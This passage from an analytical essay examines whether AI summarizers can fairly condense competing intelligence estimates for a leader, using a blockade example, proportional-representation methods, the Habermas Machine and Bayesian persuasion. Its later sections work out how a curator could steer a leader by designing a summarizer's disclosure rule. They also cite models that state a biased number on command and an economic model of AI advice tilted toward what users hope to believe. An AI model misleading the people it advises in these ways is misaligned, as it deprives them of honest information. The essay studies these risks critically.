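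It is less clear whether readers notice. Participants in Xu and colleagues' experiment trusted summaries of harms and of benefits about equally, but nobody saw a balanced summary, so we can't tell whether people would have trusted one more. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, from beSpacific, describes two experiments in which 2,582 participants wrote about public issues while an AI writing assistant suggested slanted text. Their views moved toward that slant. Warning some of them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not help, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. This finding may not carry over to briefings, because people may absorb words they put into their own text more than words they only read.

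Few readers check the sources of AI summaries. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked on a source cited in Google's AI summary in 1 percent of visits to results pages with a summary. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of those visits, and in 15 percent of visits to pages without a summary. The data are observational, and people may ask different kinds of questions when a summary appears.

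*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study of chatbots in which people clicked on references about 12 percent of the time with ChatGPT. They were satisfied with the answers, even those from a system whose references were less accurate. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes a large experiment in which citations made people trust an AI answer more, even when the links were wrong or invented. So source notes in a briefing could raise the leader's trust in it even if nobody checks them.

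None of these experiments tested officials. Presidents and ministers differ from search users in ways that could help or hurt. They have staff who can read the originals, and they can summon the head of the fifth agency and ask. But they also have less time per subject than almost anyone, and they often know little about the strait or weapon in question. Xu and colleagues found summaries of benefits most persuasive to readers who knew little about the subject.

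## What would a fair summary of competing views look like, and can one be built?

Few readers check a briefing against its sources, so the text the leader reads has to be fair in itself. Four standards of fairness are plausible, and they would produce different briefings about the blockade.

### Four standards

The simplest standard is to give each view equal space. If a fifty-word briefing covers two views, that the chance is low and that it is high, each gets 25 words. If each agency's estimate counts as a separate view, each gets ten words, and the four low estimates get forty in total. The split depends on how someone groups the agencies before the writing starts.

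Another standard gives each view space in proportion to its support, which here means forty words for the four agencies and ten for the fifth. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) defend it in *Generative Social Choice* with a case where nine people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite. A summary that gives both opinions the same length can be "highly misleading", because it doesn't show how uneven the split is.

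A summary could also divide space by the strength of the evidence. If the four low estimates rest on one intercepted message and the fifth agency has one source in the hostile state's navy, each side has one source and gets 25 words. If each of the four has its own source, the split goes back to 40 and 10. Counting sources treats them all as equally good, which is rarely true, so somebody has to grade them. George wanted independent evaluators to do this. A custodian who grades the evidence while writing the briefing is also acting as an adviser.

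Finally, a briefing could give the most space to whatever might change the decision. The differences among the low estimates hardly matter, because raising the lowest from 15 to 25 percent would move the average of all five only from 30 to 32 percent, still below the leader's threshold of one in three. The decision depends on how much the leader trusts the fifth agency, so most of the briefing should cover that agency's estimate and the reasons for and against believing it.

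| Standard | Words on the four low estimates | Words on the fifth agency's 70 percent | Combined estimate if the leader weights each side by its space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal space, two views | 25 | 25 | 45 percent |
| Space by support | 40 | 10 | 30 percent |
| Space by strength of evidence | 25 if the four share a source, 40 if they don't | 25 or 10 | 45 or 30 percent |
| Space by effect on the decision | About 15 | About 35 | 55 percent |

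A hurried leader might judge how much weight each case deserves by its length. The estimates in the last column fall on both sides of one in three, so the choice of standard could decide whether that leader mobilizes. Stating how many agencies hold each view takes only a few words and makes the leader less likely to confuse length with weight. The count matters most under the decision standard, which gives a lone dissent far more space than its share of the agencies would.

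George would probably have rejected space by support. His custodian strengthens the weaker advocates, while proportional space gives the largest party the most room.

### The mathematics of proportionality

Giving each view space according to its support has the best-developed theory, which comes from research on electing committees. A k-paragraph summary of n people's views satisfies "justified representation" if, whenever at least n/k people all approve of the same statement, at least one of those people approves of something in the summary.

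With five agencies and three paragraphs, n/k is 5/3, or about 1.67, so a group needs at least two agencies to have a claim to a paragraph. The fifth agency is alone, so it has no claim. A lone dissenter has a claim only if there are at least as many paragraphs as agencies.

The condition is also easy to meet. Here, one paragraph saying "about 20 percent" would satisfy it and leave the other two paragraphs to the writer's discretion. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) makes the same point about a list of seven opinions, where two very popular ones might satisfy the condition and leave the other five unconstrained.

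*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposes a stricter version called balanced justified representation. It matches each person to one paragraph, and each paragraph has to represent n/k people, rounded up or down. The summary fails if there is a group of at least n/k people who would all rate the same alternative statement at or above some level, and who all rate their own paragraphs below that level.

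Even this version permits a bad briefing. Suppose the three paragraphs put the chance at 15, 20 and 25 percent. The agency at 15 gets the first paragraph, the two at 20 get the second, and the agency at 25 shares the third with the fifth agency, which puts the chance at 70 percent. Only the fifth agency is badly represented, and one agency is too small a group to object, so the briefing passes without mentioning its estimate.

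Counting words instead of paragraphs helps. In the version by Boehmer and colleagues, a group of x people out of n controls x/n of the words, so a statement of c words in a summary of B words needs at least cn/B supporters. With five agencies and fifty words, a ten-word statement needs 10 × 5 / 50 = 1 agency. The fifth agency could include "One agency says 70 percent, citing mines loaded at port", but an eleventh word would require a second supporter. Each person's share shrinks as the group grows. In one of their tests, 80 people shared 160 words, so a lone dissenter controlled two.

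These rules suit opinion surveys, where the summary reports what people think and how many of them think it. The agencies, however, are estimating something that will turn out to be true or false. Four of them can be wrong together, as most American agencies were about Iraq's nuclear program in 2002, when one bureau dissented.

A briefing for a leader should therefore also report a dissent, however few agencies hold it, if a leader who trusted the dissenters somewhat more than the others would decide differently. It should give the dissent's figure, its main reason and the number of agencies behind it. The 70 percent estimate qualifies because giving it a weight of only about 0.27 would change the decision. If the fifth agency had said 35 percent, the weight needed would be about 0.89, and the briefing could give just its figure.

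This rule has weaknesses too. The writer has to know the leader's threshold, and a writer who guesses it makes part of the leader's decision. If nobody will name a threshold, the safest course is to print every estimate. Agencies might also learn that alarming figures get more space. Naming the agency behind each figure would discourage this a little, because its false alarms would be on record.

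### Generative social choice

Language models tend to underrepresent minority views, and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) calls for techniques that represent diverse perspectives without collapsing them into a false consensus. Several methods partly do this. Each is designed for a particular goal, which determines the standard of fairness it serves.

Generative social choice, the approach of Fish and colleagues, aims at balanced justified representation. A language model does two jobs in it. It predicts how well a given statement would capture a given person's view, and it writes new statements for groups of people. The procedure runs as follows:

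1. Divide the number of people by the number of statements to get the group size.
2. Have the model write candidate statements. For each one, find the group of that size that would rate it highest, and note the lowest rating within the group.
3. Choose the candidate whose lowest rating is best, and set that group aside.
4. Repeat with the remaining people until the summary is full.

With three paragraphs, the five agencies would be split into groups of two, two and one. The two agencies at 20 percent would share the first paragraph, and the agencies at 15 and 25 would share the second. The fifth agency would have the last paragraph to itself, so the summary would include its 70 percent figure, although the theory doesn't guarantee this. With only two paragraphs, the groups would have three and two members. The fifth agency would have to share with the agency at 15 or the one at 25, and the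 model would search for a statement both could accept, perhaps that the risk is real but hard to judge.

To test the method, Fish and colleagues surveyed 100 Americans about abortion and used GPT-4o to help turn their answers into five statements. They then asked 100 other Americans to rate the statements and matched twenty raters to each one. Of these raters, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Five statements that GPT-4o wrote in response to a single request did nearly as well, at 78.

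The researchers also looked for groups that would have preferred a statement from the rival list. The largest had five members, who wanted a statement calling for abortion to be a crime in all cases. A group needed twenty members to be entitled to a statement, so the method worked as designed in leaving those five without one.

Boehmer and colleagues built a version with a word limit, called PROSE, and tested it on drug reviews and on residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. They sampled alternative statements and counted how many revealed a group that had received less than its share. On one set of reviews, 19 percent did so for PROSE's summary, compared with 65 percent when GPT-4o was given only the reviews and an instruction to be proportional. On the Bowling Green suggestions, the figures were 5 and 13 percent. GPT-4o also estimated how satisfied people would be,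 so these results depend on one model's guesses. They still suggest that an instruction to be proportional is a poor substitute for a procedure that checks proportionality.

Both systems serve the standard that a view should get space in proportion to its support. Fish and colleagues also suggest a safeguard that would suit a handful of agencies. The participants would vote on the finished list and on one another's statements, and the organizers would reject the list if the votes on any participant's statement showed that a group had not received its share.

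### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine writes one statement for a whole group. A team at Google DeepMind built it and named it after the political theorist Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with British participants, usually in groups of five. The process has these steps:

1. Each member privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
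2. A language model writes many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the top candidates.
5. The members rank those candidates themselves and write private critiques of the winner.
6. The system writes revised statements in response to the critiques, and the members vote again.

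When the system competed with human mediators, who had some training and a financial incentive but were not professionals, group members preferred its statements 56 percent of the time. Outside raters saw no significant difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarized the opinions or in whether they included the minority view. Minorities made up 29 percent of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the system's initial statements, which rose to 0.36 after the critiques.

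The system maximizes endorsement. Its initial statements gave each view space in proportion to its support, and the critiques moved them slightly further toward the minority. But wide endorsement is a doubtful goal for a briefing. In one of the trials, the share of groups in unanimous agreement rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent during the sessions. That is a success for citizens seeking common ground, but George counted it as a malfunction when advisers settle their differences before the leader hears them. On the blockade, the system would favor a vague sentence that all five agencies could accept.

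*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) objects that the tests cannot distinguish people who reasoned their way to common ground from people who accepted agreeable wording. Comparison groups whose members rated one another's opinions without mediation did not move closer together, so exposure to other views alone does not explain the change, but agreeable wording still could. The system also doesn't check facts, so if the four low estimates rest on a forged message, its statement will too.

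The voting rule matters as much as the wording. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes it as something designers can adjust to favor minorities. An earlier version of the system was tested with settings ranging from counting everyone's preferences equally to counting only those of the most dissenting member.

Such a setting could decide the blockade question. Suppose the statement has to be a single percentage, and each agency dislikes it in proportion to its distance from the agency's own estimate. Total dislike is lowest at 20 percent. The unhappiest agency's dislike is lowest at 42.5 percent, halfway between the lowest estimate, 15, and the highest, 70. The leader would mobilize after reading 42.5 percent, which no agency proposed, but not after reading 20 percent.

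The critique round is the part most worth borrowing. Each agency could read a draft briefing and object to how its own view was described, much as Gray's colleagues could correct the record of a meeting. In the experiments, the critique round gave minorities more weight without a quota.

### Combining beliefs before writing

When a model combines views and writes prose in one step, its choice of words can hide a decision about content. Aghaebe and colleagues separated the two jobs for film reviews. A model first read each review and recorded the critic's verdict on seven aspects, such as plot, script and pacing. A formula then found the set of verdicts that disagreed least, in total, with all the critics' verdicts. A model then put the result into sentences, with no decisions left to make about whose view to include.

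Weak models benefited most. The smallest Llama model's score for showing contrasts rose from 1.2 to 6.4 out of 10. GPT-5's score fell from 6.7 to 5.4 when the writing prompt was equally elaborate.

A formula that minimizes total disagreement favors the majority. If a model reduces each agency's paper to a yes or no on whether the chance exceeds one in three, and four papers come out as "no" and one as "yes", the result is "no" because that answer disagrees with only one agency. The method therefore comes closest to allocating space by support, and on a yes-or-no question like this it gives the dissent no space.

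The extraction step is more useful for a briefing than the formula. It could produce a table of each agency's estimate, confidence, date and source, which staff could check line by line before anyone writes any prose. An office could then apply the rule about decisive dissents to the table and skip the merging.

Lei and Huang (2025), in *Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs*, also added a structured step before the writing. Their software charted the events in left, centre and right news articles about the same story, marked which events several articles shared, and gave the chart to a language model. This lowered the polarization score of GPT-4's summaries from 75.9 to 31.8, where lower is better. A simpler method may achieve some of this gain, since giving GPT-3.5 a single worked example lowered its score from 77.3 to 44.3.

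The method is meant to remove slant, which is different from preserving dissent. It treats an event reported in only one article as a possible sign of bias. If only the fifth agency reported that ships were loading mines, the method would treat that agency's most important evidence as a possible sign of bias.

### Better drafts and better instructions

Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, had a small Llama model write nine summaries of one political side's arguments in a set of articles. Another model scored each summary for coverage, the share of the side's key points it included, and faithfulness, the share of the summary's points that the articles supported. The researchers kept the summary with the best score.

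Human readers found that a single ordinary summary covered about 35 percent of the key points and the best of nine covered 41 percent. Further training on such selections raised coverage to only 44 percent. Prompting methods, such as having the model criticize its own draft or several copies debate, helped less. A stronger model would probably start from a higher figure.

This technique, called reranking, doesn't serve any of the four standards by itself. It improves the account of one side without settling how to divide space between sides. But an office could score the drafts differently. A model could answer a few questions from each draft alone, such as whether any agency's estimate exceeds one in three and what that estimate is based on. The office would keep the draft whose answers best matched those from the agencies' full papers. That would serve the decision standard, though none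 of these studies has tried it.

The easiest method is to put an instruction in the prompt. Creanga, Dinu and Dinu (2026), in *The Rashomon Wikipedia*, gave a model conflicting claims from the Romanian and Turkish Wikipedia articles about Vlad the Impaler's night attack on an Ottoman army in 1462. When they simply asked for a summary, the model often chose one side's version, and a second model scored the result 0.47 out of 1 for neutrality. When they told it to preserve the conflict, attribute each claim and resolve nothing, the score rose to 1.00. A request for a diplomatic report that both sides could accept produced a score of 0.95.

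The test covers a single event. Its scoring also gave credit for what the instruction called for, since Creanga and colleagues define a neutral summary as one that represents the conflict accurately and attributes the claims without endorsing any. Still, the result is more promising than those of the parliamentary and medical tests, where the instructions failed. Those instructions called for equal attention or accuracy, while this one specified a kind of sentence ("Source A says X while Source B says Y"). That difference may explain why it worked, but nobody has compared the instructions on the same task.

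An instruction like this comes closest to equal space, because it gives every source a sentence, however weak its evidence. Creanga and colleagues warn of "false balance" when one side's account is demonstrably wrong. They also distinguish disputes over interpretation from disputes over facts. If one source reports 15,000 casualties and another reports 1,500, a summary should report the discrepancy instead of averaging the figures, but reporting both doesn't make them equally credible. The blockade estimates are closer to a dispute over facts, so a briefing that only sets them side by side leaves the leader to find out which is better supported.

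### Is any summary neutral?

Critics of these systems argue that there is no neutral way to condense a disagreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an argument by Palomo Hernández that a system's goal, training data and method of combining opinions all reflect a view of what deliberation should accomplish. The blockade example supports this. Setting the voting rule to minimize total dislike means deciding that one agency's strong objection counts for less than the comfort of four others, and the opposite setting also involves deciding whose objections count for more.

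The argument is right about the choice among good summaries, but some summaries are demonstrably worse than others. For example, "Four agencies estimate 15 to 25 percent and one estimates 70" is better under all four standards than "Agencies put the chance at about 20 percent", unless the fifth agency's evidence is worthless, and it is only three words longer. A reader can reject the worse sentence without settling what fairness means, and can likewise reject a briefing that attributes a claim to the wrong agency or says that all five agree.

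Short texts about the same disagreement can differ in how much of it they convey, and researchers can sometimes measure the difference. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) compared political parties' press releases with short statements that an AI mediator wrote for the same parties. Simulated lawmakers, based on legislative records from 2003 to 2023, rated how well each text represented them. The AI statements covered more of the range of views inside a party than its own press release did, though the size of the advantage varied across the political spectrum. The comparison favored the AI statements because parties issue press releases partly to look united, and simulated lawmakers may not judge as real ones would.

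An office can therefore rule out the worst briefings without agreeing on the best one. To choose among the rest, it needs a standard, which it should state in the briefing. The office could tell the leader in one sentence that any dissent that might change the decision gets extra space, so the space given to a view does not reflect how many agencies hold it. The agencies would also need to see that sentence, since they can't object to a standard they don't know about.

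## Does a shared summarizer put influence back in a few hands?

Even an office that states its standard of fairness has to choose that standard, and the choice affects every briefing it sends. George meant multiple advocacy to spread influence over a decision among advisers who disagree. If all their papers pass through one summarizer, that influence may re-centralize in whoever controls the summarizer, even though many advisers contributed.

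### From many papers to one text

The argument starts with a leader who has no time to read several agencies' assessments and reads one briefing instead. A point the briefing omits can affect the decision only if somebody raises it another way, so whoever shapes the briefing decides, in practice, which agencies the leader hears. When several offices share a summarizer, one set of instructions shapes all their briefings.

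Human custodians had much the same power, so the only new part is that many readers share one summarizer. Custodians have different habits, and one custodian's slant may offset another's. A shared summarizer is likely to repeat the same slant in every briefing, so a reader will not see it by comparing two briefings.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but a boss who knows little about the matter does better to approve the subordinate's proposal, as long as their goals are not too far apart. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority. Overload and urgency shift real authority to subordinates, and they are also the usual reasons for wanting a one-page summary.

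Their model gives a rough idea of how much influence the person who controls the summarizer, the curator, could have. Suppose the leader studies the papers personally in one decision out of ten and otherwise follows the curator, and the two prefer the same option 80 percent of the time. The leader gets the option they would have chosen in 10 + 0.8 × 90 = 82 percent of decisions, and the curator gets the option they prefer in 90 + 0.8 × 10 = 98 percent.

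Aghion and Tirole's subordinate recommends a project, whereas a briefing may only report facts. However, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) prove in *Bayesian Persuasion* that any rule for revealing information has an equivalent rule that recommends an action, which a rational reader then follows. A curator can therefore obey George's ban on giving advice and still steer the leader by choosing which facts to report.

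### Steering a leader who knows the rule

Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge initially believes there is a 30 percent chance that the defendant is guilty, and convicts if the evidence raises it to at least 50 percent. The prosecutor must report everything the investigation finds, but chooses how to investigate. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60 percent of the time, although she knows that only 30 percent of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion, after Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

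The same method works on the blockade. Suppose the leader starts with the majority's average estimate, a 20 percent chance of a blockade, and will mobilize if that chance reaches one in three. The curator knows whether a blockade is coming and wants mobilization either way. In 100 such cases, a blockade is coming in 20. The curator's rule is to send an alarming briefing in all 20 of those cases and in 40 of the other 80, and a calm briefing in the remaining 40.

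A leader who knows this rule and reads an alarming briefing reasons that 20 of the 60 alarms are real, a one-in-three chance that is just enough to mobilize. The leader mobilizes 60 times out of 100, compared with 20 if the curator always told the truth. A 41st false alarm would lower the chance to 20 in 61, or 32.8 percent, and the leader would ignore every alarm. In general, the highest mobilization rate the curator can obtain is the starting probability divided by the threshold, here 0.20 ÷ 0.333 = 0.60.

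| What the curator reveals | Mobilizations before a real blockade (of 20) | Needless mobilizations (of 80) | Total | Leader's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| The truth every time | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Alarm in all 20 real cases and 40 others | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

A threshold of one in three implies that the leader considers a missed blockade twice as bad as a needless mobilization, so the last column counts 2 for each missed blockade and 1 for each needless mobilization. A leader who follows the curator's briefings does no better than one who has no briefing.

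A curator who opposes mobilization has an easier job, because at 20 percent the leader already does not mobilize. This curator can reveal nothing further, for example by writing a briefing that says "agencies put the chance at about 20 percent."

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The curator knows the truth, or can find it out.
- The curator fixes the rule in advance and cannot hide or alter a briefing afterwards.
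- The leader knows the rule, shares the curator's starting estimate and reasons perfectly.
- At exactly one in three, the leader does what the curator wants. Otherwise the curator has to settle for 59 mobilizations.

The first assumption is too generous to the curator, who has only the agencies' papers. Suppose that a full reading of those papers would put the chance at 70 percent in one situation out of six and at 10 percent in the rest, which still averages 20 percent. The curator can then obtain mobilization in 43 percent of situations, compared with 17 percent under an honest briefing, a smaller but still large gap.

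The assumption about the leader is too generous. A leader who believed every alarm would mobilize all 100 times if the curator always raised one. Wording can also shift the leader's starting estimate before any evidence arrives. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) adds framing to the persuasion model. The persuader picks a general message, such as an advertising slogan, that shifts the reader's initial belief, and then reveals evidence selectively. If an opening line about "a year of rising tension" moved the leader's estimate from 20 to 25 percent, the curator could get the leader to mobilize in 73 percent of situations instead of 60. Dütting and colleagues used language models to search for effective slogans, so a curator might do the same for opening lines.

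### Why software suits the curator

The rule has to be fixed in advance because a human aide who wanted mobilization would be tempted to send an alarm in the 40 quiet cases too. If the aide were free to do so, a perfectly rational leader who knew of this bias would learn nothing from an alarm, stay at 20 percent and never mobilize.

A summarizer does not face this temptation. Someone writes its instructions before the papers arrive, and the software applies them to every set, apart from some randomness. An instruction such as "mention an estimate only if at least two agencies share it" would drop the fifth agency's 70 percent estimate every time, without anyone deciding to do so that day. Because the instructions are fixed, a slanted process can be more credible than a slanted person.

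Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Truthful AI Advisors*. They argue that language models cannot commit to a rule that outsiders have verified, so economists should treat the models' advice like unverifiable statements from any interested party. This is right about a chatbot with private instructions that an aide can rewrite every day, but it is less convincing for an office that publishes its instructions and locks them.

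Most offices would fall in between. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models a report that follows its announced rule only some of the time and otherwise carries whatever message the interested party wants. In the blockade example, suppose an aide overrides the summarizer in a quarter of cases and always sends an alarm. This alone produces 20 false alarms out of the 80 quiet cases. The locked rule can add another 20, and the curator still gets 60 percent. The curator loses nothing until the aide overrides the summarizer in more than half of cases. The false alarms then pass 40 even if the summarizer itself sends none, and the leader stops listening.

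An aide may not need a locked rule. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) examines a persuader who privately runs many experiments and shows the reader only selected results, along with how each experiment worked. Under a simple condition, the persuader does as well as one who commits in advance, even though the reader expects the selection. An aide can similarly request twenty drafts under twenty instructions and forward one, now that drafts take minutes instead of hours. The comparison is loose, because twenty drafts of the same five papers contain no new evidence about the blockade.

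### When a rival curator restores the truth

Suppose a second curator has the same files and opposes mobilization. The first curator's rule produces 60 alarms, 40 of them false. The second can gain by pointing out the false ones, because the leader then mobilizes only in the 20 real cases. If the second curator tries to keep the leader's estimate at "about 20 percent", the first gains by raising alarms. Each can add to what the leader knows but can't remove what the other has revealed. Whenever the leader is uncertain, one of the two wants to reveal more, so the leader learns the truth and mobilizes in 20 percent of situations.

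Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) prove this in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* for directly opposed persuaders whose payoffs are suitably nonlinear in the reader's beliefs, as they are when a decision flips at a threshold. The curators must be opposed for this result to hold. If both want mobilization, they can settle on the 60 percent rule, and neither gains by disclosing more.

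The proof also requires that each curator can get any information the other can, at no cost, and that neither has private knowledge beforehand. The leader must be able to absorb everything without effort, so that neither curator can drown out the other with useless messages. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) relaxes one condition by letting each persuader's evidence be independent of the other's. It finds that with two possible states of the world, such as blockade or no blockade, opposed persuaders almost always still reveal the truth.

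Access to evidence matters more. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica 2011) gives an example in which two drug companies can each publish trials of their own drug only. Half of the customers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug probably works well. If both companies stay silent, each sells to 25 percent of customers. If both publish, each sells to 34 percent. But a company that publishes alone sells to 20 percent while its rival sells to 40, so both stay silent. If each company could also publish trials of the other's drug, all the information about both drugs would become public.

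Government departments are often in the drug companies' position. The navy knows the flaws in its blockade plan, the air force knows the flaws in its own plan, and neither wants to disclose them first. Two rival summarizers would not help if each read only one department's papers. Secrecy rules make this a practical problem, because the fifth agency's paper may be on a network that only one summarizer can access.

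The order in which people speak also matters. Gentzkow and Kamenica warn that when persuaders take turns, each may stay quiet for fear of prompting further revelations. The laboratory evidence in Wu and Ye's *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* is more encouraging. They compared a single persuader with two who revealed information publicly, one after the other. The single persuader sent noisy messages and the reader followed them, as Kamenica and Gentzkow predict. The two competitors revealed more in total, partly because the first used noisy messages less.

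### Who holds the influence?

A summarizer's influence could end up with the company that built the model, the official who writes its instructions, the aide who chooses its inputs, the agencies that write for it, or the leader who reads the result.

The developer affects every briefing the model writes, in every office that uses it. Governments already worry about this. The Defense Department signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025, and the two then disagreed about limits on the use of Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department wanted access for all lawful purposes. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026, according to an order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*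 (2026).

On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to see a national-security risk in keeping Claude in its systems, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said it disagreed with the ruling and was considering further review.

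A month earlier, a federal judge in San Francisco had reached the opposite result, finding a parallel designation under another law unlawful. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she described the government's record as "slim". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objected on behalf of a think tank allied with the administration that the judge had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

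The case shows that officials see a risk in relying on a developer that limits how they use its model, and two appeals judges found the officials' grounds sufficient. The courts were ruling on refusals and control, though, and nobody accused Claude of slanting a summary. The case also suggests that the government can influence developers, since a company that fears losing government business has a reason to build a summarizer that suits the current administration. The administration's opponents worry about a different developer. Wilkinson reports that more than 30 civic groups asked the White House budget office in February 2026 to remove Grok from federal agencies, partly because of concerns about its neutrality.

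A developer's influence is broad but imprecise. The people who trained the model months ago knew nothing about this blockade. Their training may have biased the model toward force or against a particular country, but they could not tailor the briefing to this decision.

A shared summarizer can give the official who writes its instructions influence over the summaries. That official is the closest match to Kamenica and Gentzkow's persuader, since they set a rule in advance that turns evidence into messages. They choose the length, the standard of fairness and whether the summary names the agencies, and each choice looks routine. In Kennedy and colleagues' test of political slant, telling GPT-5 to write from the left changed its summaries far more than any drift of its own did.

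The aide who chooses the inputs can have as much influence without changing the instructions. Andrew Hall and Sho Miyazaki asked five AI models from three companies which party voters should support in a Japanese election. Stanford APARC reports that the models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning views. The researchers attribute this as much to what the models could read as to their training. They explain in Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* that news organizations increasingly block AI companies from collecting their articles, while some campaign websites stay open and models treat them as neutral data. The missing articles were enough to skew the recommendations without anyone deliberately slanting the models. An aide who leaves the fifth agency's annex out of the folder could skew a briefing in the same way, on purpose or by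 accident.

Agencies can also learn to write for the summarizer. Political parties already adapt their messages so that chatbots will pick them up, according to XYZ's *When chatbots become political advisers*. An agency that knew how summarizers work would put its number in the first line, cut its caveats and get a friendly agency to repeat the claim in other words. The tests of omission and repetition suggest that these tricks would often work. If every agency cut its caveats, even an accurate summarizer would have none to report. These tricks would also favor agencies with enough staff to experiment with the summarizer, and George's custodian should correct that imbalance of resources.

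Finally, the influence may return to the leader in a misleading form. In *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns that AI may amplify leaders' biases by giving them back their own assumptions "with the authority of objective analysis". Leaders can usually recognize a flatterer, but a neutral-looking digest of five agencies' analyses does not look like flattery.

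An economic model by Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, explains why discounting the flattery would not fully solve this. The AI in their model has more information than the person it advises, and its objective includes both accuracy and how good the person feels about the outcome, so it tilts its advice toward what the person would like to believe. According to their summary in The Living Library, alert readers correct for the tilt but still learn less, because the AI's messages respond less to the facts. The distortion matters most when people's hopes diverge from what they already believe, as with a leader who fears a blockade but badly wants to avoid mobilizing. Egorov and Sonin modeled political advice to individuals and did not test any actual system. In their model, better-informed people also get less tilted advice, which is a reason for leaders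 to read more than the briefing.

A leader can become more powerful and worse informed at the same time. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that AI will concentrate power in the presidency, and in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026) expects a model built around the Oval Office. Such a model could free a president from depending on the departments. But it would also make it harder for the departments to tell the president something unwelcome, and someone would still have to write the model's instructions.

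The official and the aide probably gain the most influence over a single decision, because they know what the decision is and can see the papers. The developer's lean matters more over many decisions, because it affects every office that uses the model.

### Is a summarizer safer than an aide?

Defenders of AI summarizers can make four points in reply, each partly right: a model has no career to advance, people can inspect its instructions, a second opinion costs almost nothing, and readers can open the original papers with one click.

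#### A model has no ambitions

A summarizer has no ambition to become Secretary of State and no old quarrel with the fifth agency, so it has no equivalent of Brzezinski's rivalry with Vance. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested what models do when given an interest of their own. Eight models each saw a number between 0 and 1 and wrote a message to a reader who would try to guess it. The rules rewarded the model when the reader guessed too high by a small amount, called the bias. Economic theory predicts that such an adviser will reveal only a range, but the models mostly stated the true number plus the bias. When the bias was 0.01, 99.5 percent of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum.

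A reader who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the truth, so this is a clumsy way to mislead. But a leader who doesn't know about a four-point bias sees an average of 34 percent instead of 30, and mobilizes. Telling the models to maximize their own reward made almost no difference. When the researchers told them how many ranges the theory recommended, however, the reasoning models used a correct range in 20 to 99 percent of messages. These models didn't work out a subtle deception themselves but could carry one out when given the plan, so the ambitions that matter are those of the people instructing them.

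#### Anyone can inspect the rule

A summarizer's instructions fit on a page and are easier to document than an aide's habits, but knowing them protects a leader only if the leader can also reject them. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, a judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation and still convicts 60 percent of the time. The judge has to accept that design, whereas a president can order new rules, as Eisenhower did when he had Cutler design his system. Somebody would first have to notice that an instruction about length or agreement between agencies was depriving the leader of information. The instructions also reveal only part of the process, since nobody can read the leanings a model acquired in training from its weights the way they can read a prompt.

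#### Second opinions are cheap

This is the strongest of the four points, because the theory of competing persuaders supports it and software makes it affordable. A rival summarizer needs different instructions and a few minutes, while a human rival to the national security advisor would need a staff and an office. The leader could read two fifty-word briefings in less than a minute, so neither side could easily keep the other from being heard.

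But the second opinion has to come from a curator with the opposite aim. Running the same summarizer twice, or asking another model for a neutral summary, gives the leader two curators with similar aims and probably some of the same errors. The theory supports one briefing that makes the best case for mobilizing and another that makes the best case against it, both drawn from all five papers. It also assumes that each side's claims can be verified, but summarizers sometimes change what they report, so somebody would have to check each briefing against the papers. Each curator has a good reason to check the other's briefing.

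#### The originals are one click away

A leader who doubts a briefing can open the papers, which limits how far a curator can stray. In Aghion and Tirole's model, however, formal authority becomes real only when the boss gets informed, and few people open the sources behind an AI summary. Having the originals at hand may not be enough even for experts doing the analysis themselves.

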